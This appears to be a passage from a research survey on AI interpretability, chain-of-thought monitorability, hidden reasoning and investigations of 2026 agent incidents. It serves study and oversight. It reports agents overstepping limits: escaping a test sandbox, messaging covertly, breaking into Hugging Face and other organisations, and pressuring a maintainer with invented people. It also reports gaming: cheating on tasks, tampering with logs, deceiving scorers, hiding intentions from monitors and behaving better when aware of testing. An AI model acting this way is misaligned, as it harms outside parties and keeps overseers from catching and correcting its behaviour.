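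According to cheema, the Mythos 5.2 card gives little or no estimate of how awareness of being tested changed that model's behaviour, in either direction. An outside test that did not use the model's internals suggests that the effect may be large. The test used Claude Fable 5.2, which is the same model as Mythos 5.2 with stronger safeguards against misuse. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave it a task with a tempting forbidden shortcut, and it took the shortcut in 34 per cent of runs. When peralice added a sentence saying that the task belonged to a benchmark of agent behaviour, the rate fell to 7 per cent. The same sentence reduced Fable 5.1's rate only from 57 to 53 per cent. The test was a few days' work on one task, and peralice calls it very tentative. But it measures how awareness changes behaviour, which matters most for interpreting the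 audit, and anyone with ordinary access to the model could repeat it.

### Effects on training, safeguards and release

The foreign-language answers led Anthropic to a specific fault in its training data that it could correct. It is much harder to find a case where signs of concealment or test awareness led the company to delay a model or add a safeguard.

Anthropic limited access to Mythos Preview, but its *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) rated the model's risk as very low, though higher than that of earlier models. The company cited its interpretability work there as reassurance that recent models had not been hiding harmful goals, and described the amount of that work as "limited". This white-box evidence thus supported a favourable assessment that already rested mainly on other evidence, such as experience with earlier models.

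The rating later rose from very low to low. In the card for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, Anthropic attributed the change to greater uncertainty after incidents in cybersecurity tests. Earlier signs of test awareness had not changed the rating, although Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) lists among its limitations that such awareness may be more common than the company believes.

The rating was still low when Anthropic released Opus 5.5 in September and Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 in November. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, Mowshowitz (2026) tentatively agreed with that rating for the November models but complained that Anthropic gathers a great deal of data and then decides largely by feel. The extra restrictions on Fable 5.2 concern biology and cybersecurity. Anthropic presents them in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) as protection against misuse, and they were not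 a response to the 43 per cent.

### How reliable interpretability can become

Dario Amodei, first author of the 2016 paper on accidents and now Anthropic's chief executive, made the best-known case for urgent work on interpretability in a 2025 essay. He argued that AI was becoming powerful faster than researchers were learning to understand it, and that society should not depend on systems whose workings nobody understood. He set a goal for interpretability to reliably detect most problems in a model by 2027.

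A month earlier, Google DeepMind's interpretability team had published disappointing results with sparse autoencoders. The team wanted to detect harmful requests, including kinds that were missing from the training examples. A linear probe, which is a weighted sum of activations fitted to labelled examples, did better than classifiers built from sparse-autoencoder features. The team then made sparse autoencoders a lower priority. The result is strong evidence against using them for a task where labelled examples exist, but weaker evidence about the search for unknown flaws, because nobody can label examples of a problem they have not thought of.

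By December 2025, the same team had given up on fully reverse-engineering models. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, Nanda, Engels and colleagues (2025) proposed choosing problems that matter for safety and measuring progress by experiment. They also wrote that most existing techniques struggle with large models that reason at length and act as agents in complex environments. The systems most likely to cause serious accidents fit this description.

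Anthropic's team has moved in a similar direction. In *Interpretability team priorities update* (December 2026), Lindsey announced that the team had shifted from seeking a complete account of how models work to research that could help with safety within about 18 months. Lindsey's reason for urgency, which Amodei's essay would support, is that Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, so there is less for a person to read. The two companies' teams now disagree less about methods than the debate of 2025 would suggest. Neither is counting on a full explanation of a frontier model soon, and both think partial tools are worth using.

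Critics of the system cards doubt that partial tools can support the conclusions Anthropic draws. One critic of the Opus 4.8 card noted that exploitation appeared in the model's activations in 0.5 per cent of episodes, but in its written reasoning in only 0.1 per cent. If the activation readings are accurate, people who read only the reasoning miss most cases. If they are not, the tool meant to catch those cases is unreliable. The awareness suggested by the activations may also be real but harmless, and the card gives no easy way to tell which explanation is correct. The same critic objected that the judges in Anthropic's audit were also Claude models, which may share the blind spots of the model they were judging.

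Experiments can test some of these doubts. Training examples that people could read confirmed the finding in the language case, and a change in behaviour that a random pattern did not match confirmed the one in the odd-number case. The awareness scores have no comparable confirmation. It is reasonable to rely on interpretability for leads to check by other means, but not yet to show that a model has no hidden problem. Amodei's goal for 2027 would require that assurance for most problems.

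### What outsiders can check

A system card can establish that a particular behaviour occurred, especially when the developer publishes the transcript. Admissions of faults are fairly credible, because a company has little reason to invent them in its own product. A card is much weaker evidence that a fault is rare or absent, because the developer chooses the tests, the thresholds and the cases to publish, and may leave out commercially sensitive details. Anthropic blacked out parts of its risk report on Mythos Preview, for instance, though it planned to show some outside reviewers the full text and ask them whether the omissions were appropriate.

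Outside evaluations before release have mostly covered other questions. The research organisation METR (2026) tested Opus 5.5 for ten working days through the developer interface to judge whether the model could speed up AI research. METR did not assess whether the model was aligned, and Anthropic could review and edit the summary before METR approved the final text. For Mythos 5.2, METR again relied on the developer interface and on information from Anthropic. Neither evaluation can confirm what Anthropic found in the models' activations.

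Most published findings of this kind come from Anthropic, so there is little from other developers to compare them with. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into another company's systems. In *Unread, Not Unreadable*, Henry (2026) searched OpenAI's and METR's reports on the incident and found no mention of interpretability or activations. METR could not even question the main model involved. Henry argues that the model's internals went unread partly because the tools are immature, which is consistent with DeepMind's assessment.

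Anthropic has released its code for training natural language autoencoders and finished autoencoders for several open models. Outside researchers can use these to measure how often the autoencoders' descriptions are false, but they cannot repeat the experiments on Claude without access to its activations. The controlled interface that Casper and colleagues propose would give them that access.

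## Reading a model's written reasoning

Anyone with access to a model's chain of thought can read it, whereas the model's activations are difficult to obtain and interpret. A second language model can read far more of this written reasoning than people could. Developers use such models as monitors that flag suspicious passages so that a person can review them or software can block the next action.

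Researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and other organisations argued for this method in a joint paper, *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025). They argue, among other things, that hard tasks force a model to write. Nearly all frontier models are transformers, in which information moves only upward through the layers as the model produces each word. If a calculation is too long for one pass through the layers, the model has to write something partway and read it back as input to continue. The words are not guaranteed to keep their usual meaning, but they usually do, because models first learn to write by imitating people.

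Models also tend to write out their reasoning even when they don't need to. Developers mostly reward only the final answer, so training does little to discourage a model from stating a bad intention in its reasoning. Korbak and colleagues mention models that wrote "Let's hack" while misbehaving, and one that wrote "I'm transferring money because the website instructed me to".

A model's written reasoning can answer questions that its actions leave open. The UK's AI Security Institute tested GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, in simulated cybersecurity exercises, and the model sometimes attacked targets outside the exercise. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that in a subset of these runs the model's reasoning always covered which targets were in scope, yet the model often went ahead. A log of its actions would not show whether it had overlooked the limit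 or disregarded it. The model also often wrote that the exercise might be a simulation, so the institute could not tell whether Astra would do the same to real targets.

A model's written reasoning may not be the computation that produced its answer. Davies and Bearman (2026), in *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, describe three ways the text can mislead. The model may settle on an answer and then write a justification for it. It may need the extra computation that writing makes possible, although the words do not describe that computation. Or the wording may carry information that a human reader cannot see. Many researchers overlook these possibilities. *Cot Is Not Explainability* (2025) estimates that 244 of 1,000 recent papers that used chains of thought also treated them as a way to make a model interpretable. The share was 16 of 42 for papers on medical AI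 and 17 of 27 for those on autonomous systems.

### What penalising bad thoughts does

OpenAI researchers led by Bowen Baker published the best-known test of this kind of monitoring in March 2025. A less capable language model read the reasoning of a model in training and checked it for signs of cheating, such as exploiting a flaw in how its work was scored. This monitor caught misbehaviour more effectively than one that saw only the model's actions. Hashim (2026) notes in *What's neuralese and why is everyone so concerned about it?* that OpenAI credited the method with catching misaligned behaviour during the training of a new model.

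Baker's team found that penalising a model whenever the monitor finds a bad intention pushes the model to hide its intentions instead of changing its behaviour. This is an example of Goodhart's law, and it is worse than having no monitor, because the developer sees clean reasoning and concludes that the cheating has stopped. A developer who does not score the reasoning can still use an alert to fix the flaw the model exploited.

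Korbak and colleagues warn that developers can also change a model's reasoning through training without meaning to. Rewarding short reasoning may remove steps that a monitor needs. The same weights produce the reasoning and the answer, so training a model to give agreeable answers may make its reasoning more agreeable too. Even fixing the flaws that models exploit could favour models whose cheating the monitor misses, over many rounds of training.

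Showing the reasoning to users has a similar drawback. Users could report problems, but the developer would then have legal and reputational reasons to train the reasoning to look safe, which could make it less useful for the developer's own inspections. Korbak and colleagues therefore make no recommendation on whether to show it.

### Slipping a hint into the question

To measure faithfulness, researchers need to know at least one thing that influenced the model's answer. Anthropic researchers led by Yanda Chen (2025) added hints to multiple-choice questions. A hint might be a remark that a Stanford professor favours answer A, or a block of data about the question that lists A as correct. If the hint changed the model's answer, they checked whether its chain of thought mentioned the hint.

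Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned using the hint 25 per cent of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39 per cent, according to *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026). Chen's team also trained models with rewards for using the hints. The models then relied on the hints more, but mentioned this less than 2 per cent of the time. Unfaithful reasoning was on average longer than faithful reasoning, so a long explanation did not indicate faithfulness.

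Young repeated the test on 12 models with published weights, using 498 questions and six kinds of hint. The admission rate ranged from 39.7 to 89.9 per cent and depended more on the model's family and training than on its size. A keyword count found acknowledgements in about 87.5 per cent of the chains of thought but only 28.6 per cent of the final answers, so someone who saw only the answers would have missed most of the acknowledgements. These figures are approximate, because results can vary with the classification method. In related work, Young applied three such methods to the same cases and got overall rates up to 12.9 percentage points apart.

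Unfaithful reasoning also occurs without planted hints. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) looked for it on standard test questions. One sign is that a model gives the same yes-or-no answer to two contradictory questions and supports it with a different argument each time. Models trained to reason at length were more faithful than others, but not entirely so.

Zaman and Srivastava, however, argue in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* that the hint test wrongly treats incomplete reasoning as unfaithful, since no short text could describe everything a network computes. In some of the models they studied, more than half of the chains of thought that failed the hint test counted as faithful by other measures.

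### Tasks that need written reasoning

The hints in Chen's experiments were so easy that a model could use them without writing anything. METR's *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite "Unfaithfulness"* (2025) tested whether models are more open about using a hint when they have to work it out. The researchers wrote 131 hints of varying difficulty. One of the harder ones gave the answer as the number of characters in a Latin phrase plus 4,002. The researchers also replaced the multiple-choice questions with mathematics problems that the models had failed in all ten attempts, so that a correct answer almost certainly came from the hint.

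METR used a looser standard of faithfulness than Anthropic had. If the clue is "7 + 8 × 2", a model might write that it dreamed of multiplying 8 by 2, then add 7 and answer 23. METR counted this as faithful because a reader can follow every step of the calculation, even though the dream is made up. An answer of 23 credited to "divine inspiration", with no calculation shown, would not count.

By this standard, models almost always showed their reasoning when they could not use the clue without writing. In 21,272 such runs, METR found only three in which a model plausibly concealed both the steps and the clue. *When Chain of Thought is Necessary, Language Models Struggle to Evade Monitors*, by a Google DeepMind team, had reached a similar conclusion a month earlier. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025) summarises that paper as finding that sufficiently difficult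 tasks force models to reveal their reasoning.

METR also built a detector that read the reasoning without seeing the clue. It identified 99.3 per cent of the runs in which the model used a clue, and did nearly as well when the clue was trivial and the model had not admitted using it. A model can therefore fail the hint test and still leave enough evidence for a monitor. But the detector also flagged 3.8 per cent of honest runs. At that rate, the earlier example of a million runs with ten real incidents would produce about 38,000 false alarms.

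The experiment may also overstate how often models mention the clues they use. Claude 3.7 Sonnet ignored many of the clues more than 85 per cent of the time, so METR used an unusual prompt to make models rely on them, and that prompt could also have made models mention them more. The larger uncertainty is whether serious accidents resemble the hard clues. Planning a long deception probably requires written reasoning, but an agent can delete a customer's files with one short command. Korbak and colleagues expect many of the gravest risks to involve difficult reasoning, but accept that fewer dangerous actions will involve it as people trust AI with more important tasks.

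### Measuring what a monitor can tell

In December 2025, OpenAI researchers led by Melody Guan shifted attention from faithfulness to monitorability, which is how well a monitor can infer particular properties of a model's behaviour from its chain of thought. In their tests, a model performs a task and a monitor answers a question about what the model did. In some tests, the researchers change the task, for example by adding a hint, and the monitor judges whether the change affected the answer. In others, the monitor identifies which method the model used on a problem with few possible solutions, or judges whether the output has a property that the researchers can check, such as cheating in code.

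They score the monitor with a measure that combines two rates:

score = share of real cases caught × share of innocent cases cleared

A monitor that flags everything catches every real case but clears no innocent ones, so it scores 0. METR's detector would score 0.993 × 0.962, or about 0.96. Guan's team found that monitors that could read a model's reasoning did substantially better than those that saw only its actions, and that longer reasoning generally made a model easier to monitor. This is compatible with Chen's finding about length, because Guan's tests compared the same model reasoning for different lengths of time and covered much more than whether it admitted using a hint.

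OpenAI used the same tests on GPT-6 Astra and reported "a substantial decrease" in monitorability compared with earlier models. Astra wrote less reasoning than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and more often wrote none or almost none. When OpenAI compared chains of thought of similar length, most of the gap disappeared. In one test on health questions, the patient's opinion shifted Astra's answers, while the reasoning gave what looked like an independent justification. But Astra's final answers acknowledged the opinion more often than GPT-5.6 Sol's did, which is a reason for monitors to read both the reasoning and the answers.

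OpenAI also measured how well models can control their own reasoning by asking them to solve problems while following an instruction about the chain of thought, such as to use only lowercase letters. When the chains of thought were about 1,000 tokens (words or parts of words) long, Astra complied in 60.9 per cent of them, GPT-5.6 Sol in 16.1 per cent and GPT-5.5 Thinking in 1.7 per cent. A model that can shape its reasoning on request might also be able to shape it to mislead a monitor, although this doesn't prove that it would. OpenAI found no evidence that Astra could disguise reasoning it needed for a task, so the risk may be mostly limited to tasks it can do without written reasoning.

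Models can complete a growing set of tasks without written reasoning. OpenAI found this set "greatly expanded" in Astra, and the UK institute's tests suggested that the length of task Astra can complete this way may have risen about tenfold. Anthropic's Lindsey gave a similar reason for urgency about Mythos 5.2.

OpenAI released Astra partly because other tests suggested that it misbehaved less. The company replayed 54,218 coding tasks from its own staff, and its monitor flagged serious misbehaviour in 34 of Astra's runs and 73 of GPT-5.6 Sol's. But a monitor will also flag fewer runs if it is worse at interpreting the model. To explain the whole difference, it would have to catch Astra's serious misbehaviour at less than half the rate it catches GPT-5.6 Sol's. This seems unlikely, because many of these acts, such as deleting data without permission, are visible in the model's actions, and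 Astra's actions were easier to monitor than its predecessor's. The improvement is probably real, but its size is uncertain.

Other developers report smaller changes. Davies and Bearman note that Google DeepMind called Gemini 4 Argon "more challenging" to monitor than past models but found its reasoning legible and informative. After adjusting for length, Google DeepMind also found the model no better at controlling its reasoning than an earlier Gemini model. Anthropic reported that Claude Mythos 5.1 had slightly more control over its reasoning than Mythos Preview. Anthropic still finds unfaithful reasoning in automated audits, though less in its more powerful models.

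### What developers did after the joint appeal

Korbak and colleagues asked developers to create good tests of monitorability, publish the results in system cards, and consider them when deciding what to train and release. If monitorability fell during training, for example, a developer could go back to an earlier version of the model. They did not ask developers for a firm promise to keep reasoning readable, because training the reasoning directly might make models safer overall.

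Developers have made the most progress in publishing results. In March 2026 OpenAI became the first to report, in an ordinary system card, how much better a monitor works when it can read the model's reasoning. Davies and Bearman examined disclosures up to mid-October and judged that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind all reported this fully, but reported only partly on readability, faithfulness, the share of harmful behaviour that monitors miss, and outsiders' access to the reasoning and the model's design. The companies also define these things differently, so readers cannot use the figures to rank the companies.

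Outside evaluators still have uneven access to models' reasoning. Several developers gave METR raw chains of thought from internal models during a pilot assessment in early 2026. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, could see Astra's reasoning for two days but not GPT-5.6 Sol's, so it had to compare Astra with an older model.

OpenAI extended monitoring to all use of Astra with tools, inside and outside the company. It has said that this kind of monitoring would probably have caught its agents' July intrusion into the AI company Hugging Face. OpenAI also promised not to accept a further decline "beyond a limit" without new ways to show that its models behave well in unfamiliar conditions, but it did not specify the limit. As the appeal asked, the company measured the decline, published it and weighed it against other evidence, and it still released the model. Davies and Bearman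 conclude that damage to a developer's reputation may not be enough to preserve monitorability.

### Hidden computation in Astra

Two days before the release, The Information's *OpenAI Technique in 'Astra' Model Sparks Security Concerns* reported that Astra would reveal less of its thinking because of a new technique. An anonymous source said the technique was "recurrent depth", in which a model runs some of its layers several times before it produces the next word. This lets a smaller, cheaper model do more computation per word, so it has less need to write out its reasoning.

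OpenAI has not clearly confirmed the report. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, did not deny that Astra used recurrence, but replied that the depth of Astra's computation was "within a factor of two of GPT-4", a model from 2023. In *GPT-6 Astra, Looped Transformers, and Hidden Reasoning*, Raschka (2026) treated the claims about Astra's design as rumours and questioned whether looping is related to hiding a chain of thought. OpenAI says in the system card that it is "quite confident" that architectural changes did not cause Astra's greater control over its reasoning.

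Pachocki's reply refers to what Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah (2026) of Google DeepMind call opaque serial depth, the longest computation a model can do without an interpretable intermediate step such as written reasoning. The invented figures below show roughly how this depth varies with a model's design.

| Design | Longest hidden computation, in layers |
|---|---|
| 100 layers, each used once per word | 100 |
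| The same model with 40 of the layers used three times | 180 |
| The same model passing hidden results from word to word for 10,000 words | 1,000,000 |

The looped model stays within a factor of two of the ordinary one and must still write down long calculations. The last design could carry out an entire plan without writing any of it. A monitor would then see only the model's actions, and often could not tell from them whether a failure was deliberate. If a model did badly on a safety test, for instance, its developer could not easily tell whether it lacked the ability or was underperforming on purpose.

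Several critics worried less about Astra itself than that other companies would copy the technique and take it further (Kahn, 2026, *Why are AI safety experts alarmed by reports OpenAI's Astra model uses "recurrent depth"?*). Their concern is reasonable, but Pachocki's figure is less reassuring than it appears, whatever Astra's design. Astra can do far more without writing out its reasoning than its recent predecessors could, so a similar number of layers evidently does not mean a similar capacity for hidden reasoning.

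### Whether rules should require readable reasoning

The case for a rule is that most frontier developers value readable reasoning, but each may hesitate to make sacrifices for it if its rivals do not. Davies and Bearman describe a proposal by Rohin Shah and Anca Dragan, who both signed the joint appeal, under which a developer that departed from written reasoning would have to show that its model was no harder to monitor. The proposal relies on developers' commitments, or possibly regulation, to preserve transparent designs. Ryan Greenblatt, who also signed the appeal, and two colleagues have asked developers to report opaque serial depth and have outsiders verify it. They also want each developer to publish a policy explaining which designs could make models harder to monitor, what evidence would rule this out, and how the developer weighs monitorability against performance.

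The main drawback would be lost efficiency. Recurrent depth reportedly lets a model use less computing power for each request, and designs that reason entirely in hidden states might bring larger gains. A strict rule could leave those gains to developers in countries without one. Korbak and colleagues caution that it could also rule out safety methods that work by training the reasoning. The size of these losses is uncertain, but a limit on depth need not stop progress. In *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth*, Sheffield, Westover and colleagues (2026) find that depth has grown slowly in models with published weights and would probably keep growing slowly as developers build larger standard models. A limit could therefore allow these models while excluding designs like the last one in the table.

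A regulator could apply such a limit before training begins, when the design is easiest to change. The limit would not be enough on its own, because the measure is meant to exclude most of what happens in later training. If OpenAI is right about why Astra has greater control over its reasoning, a limit on depth would not have prevented that increase.

A rule could require that a monitor with access to a model's reasoning catch a minimum share of planted misbehaviour, and let developers choose how to achieve this. That would be better than requiring only readable text, because a developer could meet that requirement by training the reasoning to read well. In Baker's experiment, that kind of pressure taught models to hide their intentions. Some developers are already looking for ways to keep reasoning monitorable or to supplement it. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (2026) proposes making monitorability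 an aim of training, and OpenAI is investigating monitors that read activations.

Regulators could not enforce that standard yet, because developers use different tests and outsiders seldom see the raw text. Developers have legitimate reasons to restrict access, since competitors could train their own models on the reasoning and it sometimes contains dangerous information. Davies and Bearman would therefore limit access to governments, accredited researchers and other qualified evaluators. Requiring such access, along with common tests and a report on depth before training, would reduce capability only slightly and would give regulators the evidence they need to decide whether the benefits of a stricter rule would outweigh its drawbacks.

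## Investigations of accidents caused by AI agents in 2026

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI focused its monitoring of written reasoning on agents that wrote code for its own staff, and covered research work, including tests of unreleased models, less. In July, agents in one of those tests broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI, Anthropic and the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) have since published unusually detailed accounts of several such accidents, which show where people missed the warning signs.

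### The break-in at Hugging Face

The test, ExploitGym, measures whether a model can find and exploit weaknesses in software. OpenAI ran it with some safeguards off, to see the models' full ability, and in an environment that it believed was sealed off from the internet. Some agents ran on an unreleased research model and others on GPT-5.6 Sol. They could all reach a shared store of software packages, which they used to leave one another messages and later to get out to the internet. OpenAI's technical report gives this sequence of events:

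| Date | What happened | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|---|
| Around May 26 | An internal team saw an agent using the message board, and agents reaching the internet without permission | The behaviour continued |
| June 27 | An alert led responders to the test and the message board | On-call staff advised that the run need not stop |
| July 5 | After an outage, responders found that agents had taken administrator control of the store | Took the store offline, made repairs and resumed tests on July 7 |
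| July 11–13 | Agents broke into Hugging Face | Did not notice |
| July 16–17 | Hugging Face announced a break-in | Asked, as a customer, whether its own data was affected |
| July 19 | An alert showed unusual account activity inside OpenAI | Began stopping the test about five and a half hours later |
| July 20 | Staff found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files | Told Hugging Face |
| July 21 | | Disclosed the incident publicly |

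Recording a trace, the first of the five steps from unsafe behaviour to correction, mostly worked. OpenAI had stored the agents' transcripts, including their reasoning, and its monitoring systems raised alerts. People looked at the alerts and on June 27 correctly identified the source, but they did not treat it as a reason to stop. The activity may have looked normal because hacking is expected in a test of hacking ability.

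Escalation also failed. One team saw the message board in May and responders saw it in June, but in early July its existence and importance were still not apparent to the leaders responsible for handling incidents. With the invented figures used earlier, a single warning leads to correction 16.2 per cent of the time, and three independent warnings would do so 41 per cent of the time (1 − 0.838³). The chance should be higher if staff pass each warning on, because a third sign of the same behaviour is harder to dismiss than the first.

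OpenAI's response on July 5 and 6 was too narrow. Staff rebuilt the store and closed the weaknesses that the agents had exploited, but they kept using the research model, which had been partly trained while the earlier message board and internet access were available. A day after the tests resumed, agents running on that model had found another way to leave messages. Hugging Face locked the agents out on July 13, six days before the alert that led OpenAI to stop the test.

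### Causes in training

After the break-in, OpenAI searched the reasoning and actions from millions of past runs. It found that cheating had become more common over the training runs that contributed to the incident. In one task, an agent was supposed to recreate a software library without seeing the original. Instead, the agent got access to the original, copied it and earned the reward, which made similar conduct more likely. Agents had also increasingly searched their surroundings for tools nobody had meant them to use, especially when the tools they expected were missing or broken.

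In one training run, the overall rate of unauthorised communication between agents stayed roughly constant, but more serious cases, such as agents sharing data they should not have, rose sharply. A developer who tracked only the overall rate would have missed the change. OpenAI thinks the unauthorised communication developed from training with an approved tool for teamwork.

The test itself contributed to the accident. ExploitGym has 898 tasks, including 198 that no model had solved in OpenAI's own trials, and some of those may be impossible. These 198 tasks made up 22 per cent of the test but 93 per cent of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. Agents were also more likely to join the board when OpenAI let them work for longer.

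Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes a more direct test of whether a habit that grows during training causes later accidents. Researchers trained a model on 80 real training tasks that models had cheated on or could cheat on. In simulations based partly on the summer's incidents, this model broke out of its test environment and attacked other systems. The same model before that training, and several of Anthropic's public models, did not misbehave to the same degree.

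This supports OpenAI's explanation, but the training was unusually flawed. All 80 tasks allowed cheating, whereas a review that spring flagged just over 10 per cent of Anthropic's normal training tasks for faults of any kind. The attacks were also simulated, with another language model supplying the result of each action.

### Whether OpenAI's new monitor would have caught it

OpenAI says its reasoning monitor, which now also covers training and testing, would have alerted security staff more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. That is plausible, since the agents reached the internet three days before the breach and often wrote openly about what they were doing. There were also many agents, and with 50, even a monitor that had only a 10 per cent chance of catching each one would have about a 0.5 per cent chance of missing all of them (0.9⁵⁰). The real chance would be higher,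 because agents running on the same model may fool a monitor in the same way.

However, the monitor was not running on these tests in July, and OpenAI made the claim after studying the incident in detail and improving its searches for this kind of behaviour. It also published the claim without saying how many false alarms the monitor would have raised in the same weeks. A stronger test would run the monitor, unchanged, on an accident its designers had not yet studied.

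Anthropic tested its new monitors on three break-ins by its models that it had discovered in July. A monitor that reads a model's reasoning after a run caught two but missed the one that worried the company most. In that case, the model had repeatedly written that its surroundings were simulated, and the monitor treated this as true. Anthropic reports that a separate set of monitors that can block actions as they happen caught such behaviour reliably.

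An earlier alert might not have been enough in OpenAI's case, because staff received one on June 27, two weeks before the breach, and let the run continue. OpenAI's new rule for responding to alerts may therefore matter more than its new monitor. Under the rule, on-call teams should pause the activity after a severe alert unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. This makes pausing the default, whereas in June somebody would have had to make the case for stopping.

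How well the rule works will depend on the number of false alarms. Human reviewers at Anthropic have already dismissed some correct warnings about flawed training tasks as false alarms, and the tasks stayed in use longer than they should have.

### The outside inquiry at OpenAI

OpenAI let three outsiders examine the agents' behaviour. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports on six days they spent at the company. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, and Greenblatt is chief scientist at Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation. OpenAI did not pay them for the work.

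Wijk and colleagues found that about 1,200 agents had sent more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI reported that the agents were looking for solutions to their tasks, but according to Wijk and colleagues, the agents had worked out how to produce correct answers within hours of finding one another. They attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scoring program worked, because they expected it to read their transcripts and fail them for cheating. OpenAI was not using a scorer that did this. If this account is right, hiding the answers better would not have removed the main motive for the attack.

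The agents also altered the record of some of their actions in at least 96 of roughly 1,300 transcripts, about 7 per cent. The alterations the investigators found were small, obvious experiments, but more skilful ones would have been harder to spot. OpenAI says that none of the attempts it observed affected the logs that its graders or monitors see. The two accounts may concern different logs or different runs. The investigators could not resolve this because they did not see OpenAI's report before publication.

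The agents showed little sign of trying to alter their written reasoning, which often discussed the tampering explicitly. In a summary with the same title, Greenblatt (2026) adds that they seemed to be trying to deceive the scorer, but seldom people.

The inquiry was much narrower than a typical accident investigation. OpenAI and the investigators agreed on seven questions about the models involved, their instructions, their actions and their reasoning. The agreement excluded how the behaviour arose in training, whether OpenAI's safeguards worked and how well the company investigated. The inquiry is therefore good evidence of what the agents did, but the public has only OpenAI's account of why staff let the run continue on June 27.

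OpenAI could also remove any information that was not already public. The investigators could say whether anything important to their conclusions was missing. They marked one removal, of information about how OpenAI had trained and used the research model.

Access to more data changed the findings considerably. The investigators had planned to spend two days on site. At first they worked with about 285 transcripts that OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. OpenAI later invited them back and gave them 1,196 transcripts selected by a simple search for use of the message board. Some of these were also in the first set. To check for gaps, the investigators took 100 random messages and looked for the agent that had sent each one. They concluded that the agents in their collection accounted for well over 95 per cent of the relevant activity on the board.

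Many transcripts were millions of tokens long, so the investigators used GPT-5.6 Sol to read most of the material, at a cost of about $400,000. The model made errors that they did not notice for some time, and it often adopted the point of view of the agent it was reading about. It was also one of the two models that had taken part in the break-in. The investigators found no case of it lying to them, but they were not confident that they would have noticed.

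Press criticism focused on OpenAI. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, wrote that the company's monitoring had been inadequate and that it had not published the prompt it gave the agents. Wijk and colleagues describe part of the prompt, in which OpenAI told each agent to use one particular weakness and warned that any other approach would fail. The agents therefore knew they were breaking the rules of the test.

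One could also object to the inquiry because the company under investigation helped set the questions, supplied the data and made the model used to read it. The investigators are open about these limits. They say they could not have examined so much material in the time they had without AI, and they consider the exercise an excellent precedent. This is a reasonable defence of the method, but the time limit was part of the arrangement with OpenAI, and a longer inquiry could have checked more by hand.

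### Anthropic's four break-ins

Anthropic began searching its records on July 23, two days after OpenAI's disclosure. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that the company scanned 141,006 test runs and had identified three break-ins by July 24. In each case, the company had told the model that it had no internet access, but a setup error in a partner's test environment had left the connection open.

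Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that shared a name with its fictional target. Claude Mythos 5 published harmful code, which ran on 15 outside systems and gave it access to one company's data. An unreleased research model broke into a third organisation's systems, then stopped when it concluded that the systems were real. Anthropic reached two of the three organisations before publishing its findings, and neither had noticed the activity.

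The first scan relied on an AI agent to find the relevant transcripts, and the agent missed some. Anthropic found these in August while collecting records for METR, and they contained a fourth break-in, from January, by an early version of Opus 4.6. The company then searched about 481 million transcripts. A first pass picked out 9.2 million with signs of internet access, which Claude reviewed more closely. The search found the same four incidents and no others as serious. This was reassuring, but Anthropic already knew about all four when the search began, so the result is weak evidence that the search would have caught an unfamiliar kind of accident.

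Anthropic's explanation also changed. In July, it described the incidents as closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, because the models had apparently mistaken real systems for part of the exercise. The main evidence was statements to that effect in the models' reasoning. In September, Anthropic wrote that it should not have relied on those statements alone to make such strong claims about what Claude believed.

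The new assessment relied heavily on resampling, in which researchers restart a model from a chosen point in a transcript and change what it sees. When they made it clearer to Mythos 5 that its surroundings were real, the model acknowledged possible harm more often but kept attacking unless the evidence was unambiguous. Separate copies of Mythos 5 that saw individual results from the incident without the earlier context were much more likely to take them as signs of a real system. Anthropic concluded that the model had interpreted the evidence in whatever way let it continue, and that it was reckless about the consequences. The model's activations only weakly supported this.

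In July, Anthropic had cautiously noted as a hopeful sign that the newest of the three models was the one that stopped. But when researchers used the same method to rerun that model from points in its transcript, it usually continued the attack, so the original outcome may have been luck. Opus 4.7, by contrast, became much less likely to proceed when researchers added clues that nobody had authorised the attack, which suggests that clearer instructions could have helped.

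Tests before release had not revealed misbehaviour this severe, because Anthropic had never tried a hacking exercise that mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality and had no solution within the rules. Anthropic later built such an exercise, and Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in roughly 80 per cent of runs, compared with about 30 per cent for two newer models.

In a letter to Anthropic from the Office of Rep. Casar, members of Congress wrote that nothing in the company's answers suggested its own systems would ever have caught the incidents. They put the longest delay at about three months, but the January case raises that to about seven months. Anthropic, which has described its review as proactive, did choose to look and found cases that two of the victims had missed, but only after a competitor had shown it what to look for. The company has since admitted that its monitoring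 missed evaluations, "third-party evaluations above all".

### Nine of 43 runs at AISI

AISI's *Incident Report* is especially useful because it gives the total number of runs as well as the number that went wrong. AISI ran a hacking exercise 122 times across seven models and deliberately gave them internet access. In 10 runs, agents took a total of 19 unauthorised actions against real people or organisations. Nine of those runs were among the 43 with Mythos 5 (about 21 per cent), and one was among the 35 with GPT-5.6 Sol.

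In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and invented people to pressure the maintainer into accepting it, but the maintainer refused. AISI has found no evidence of resulting harm, though it says that several cases came close to causing harm and that avoiding it depended on human vigilance.

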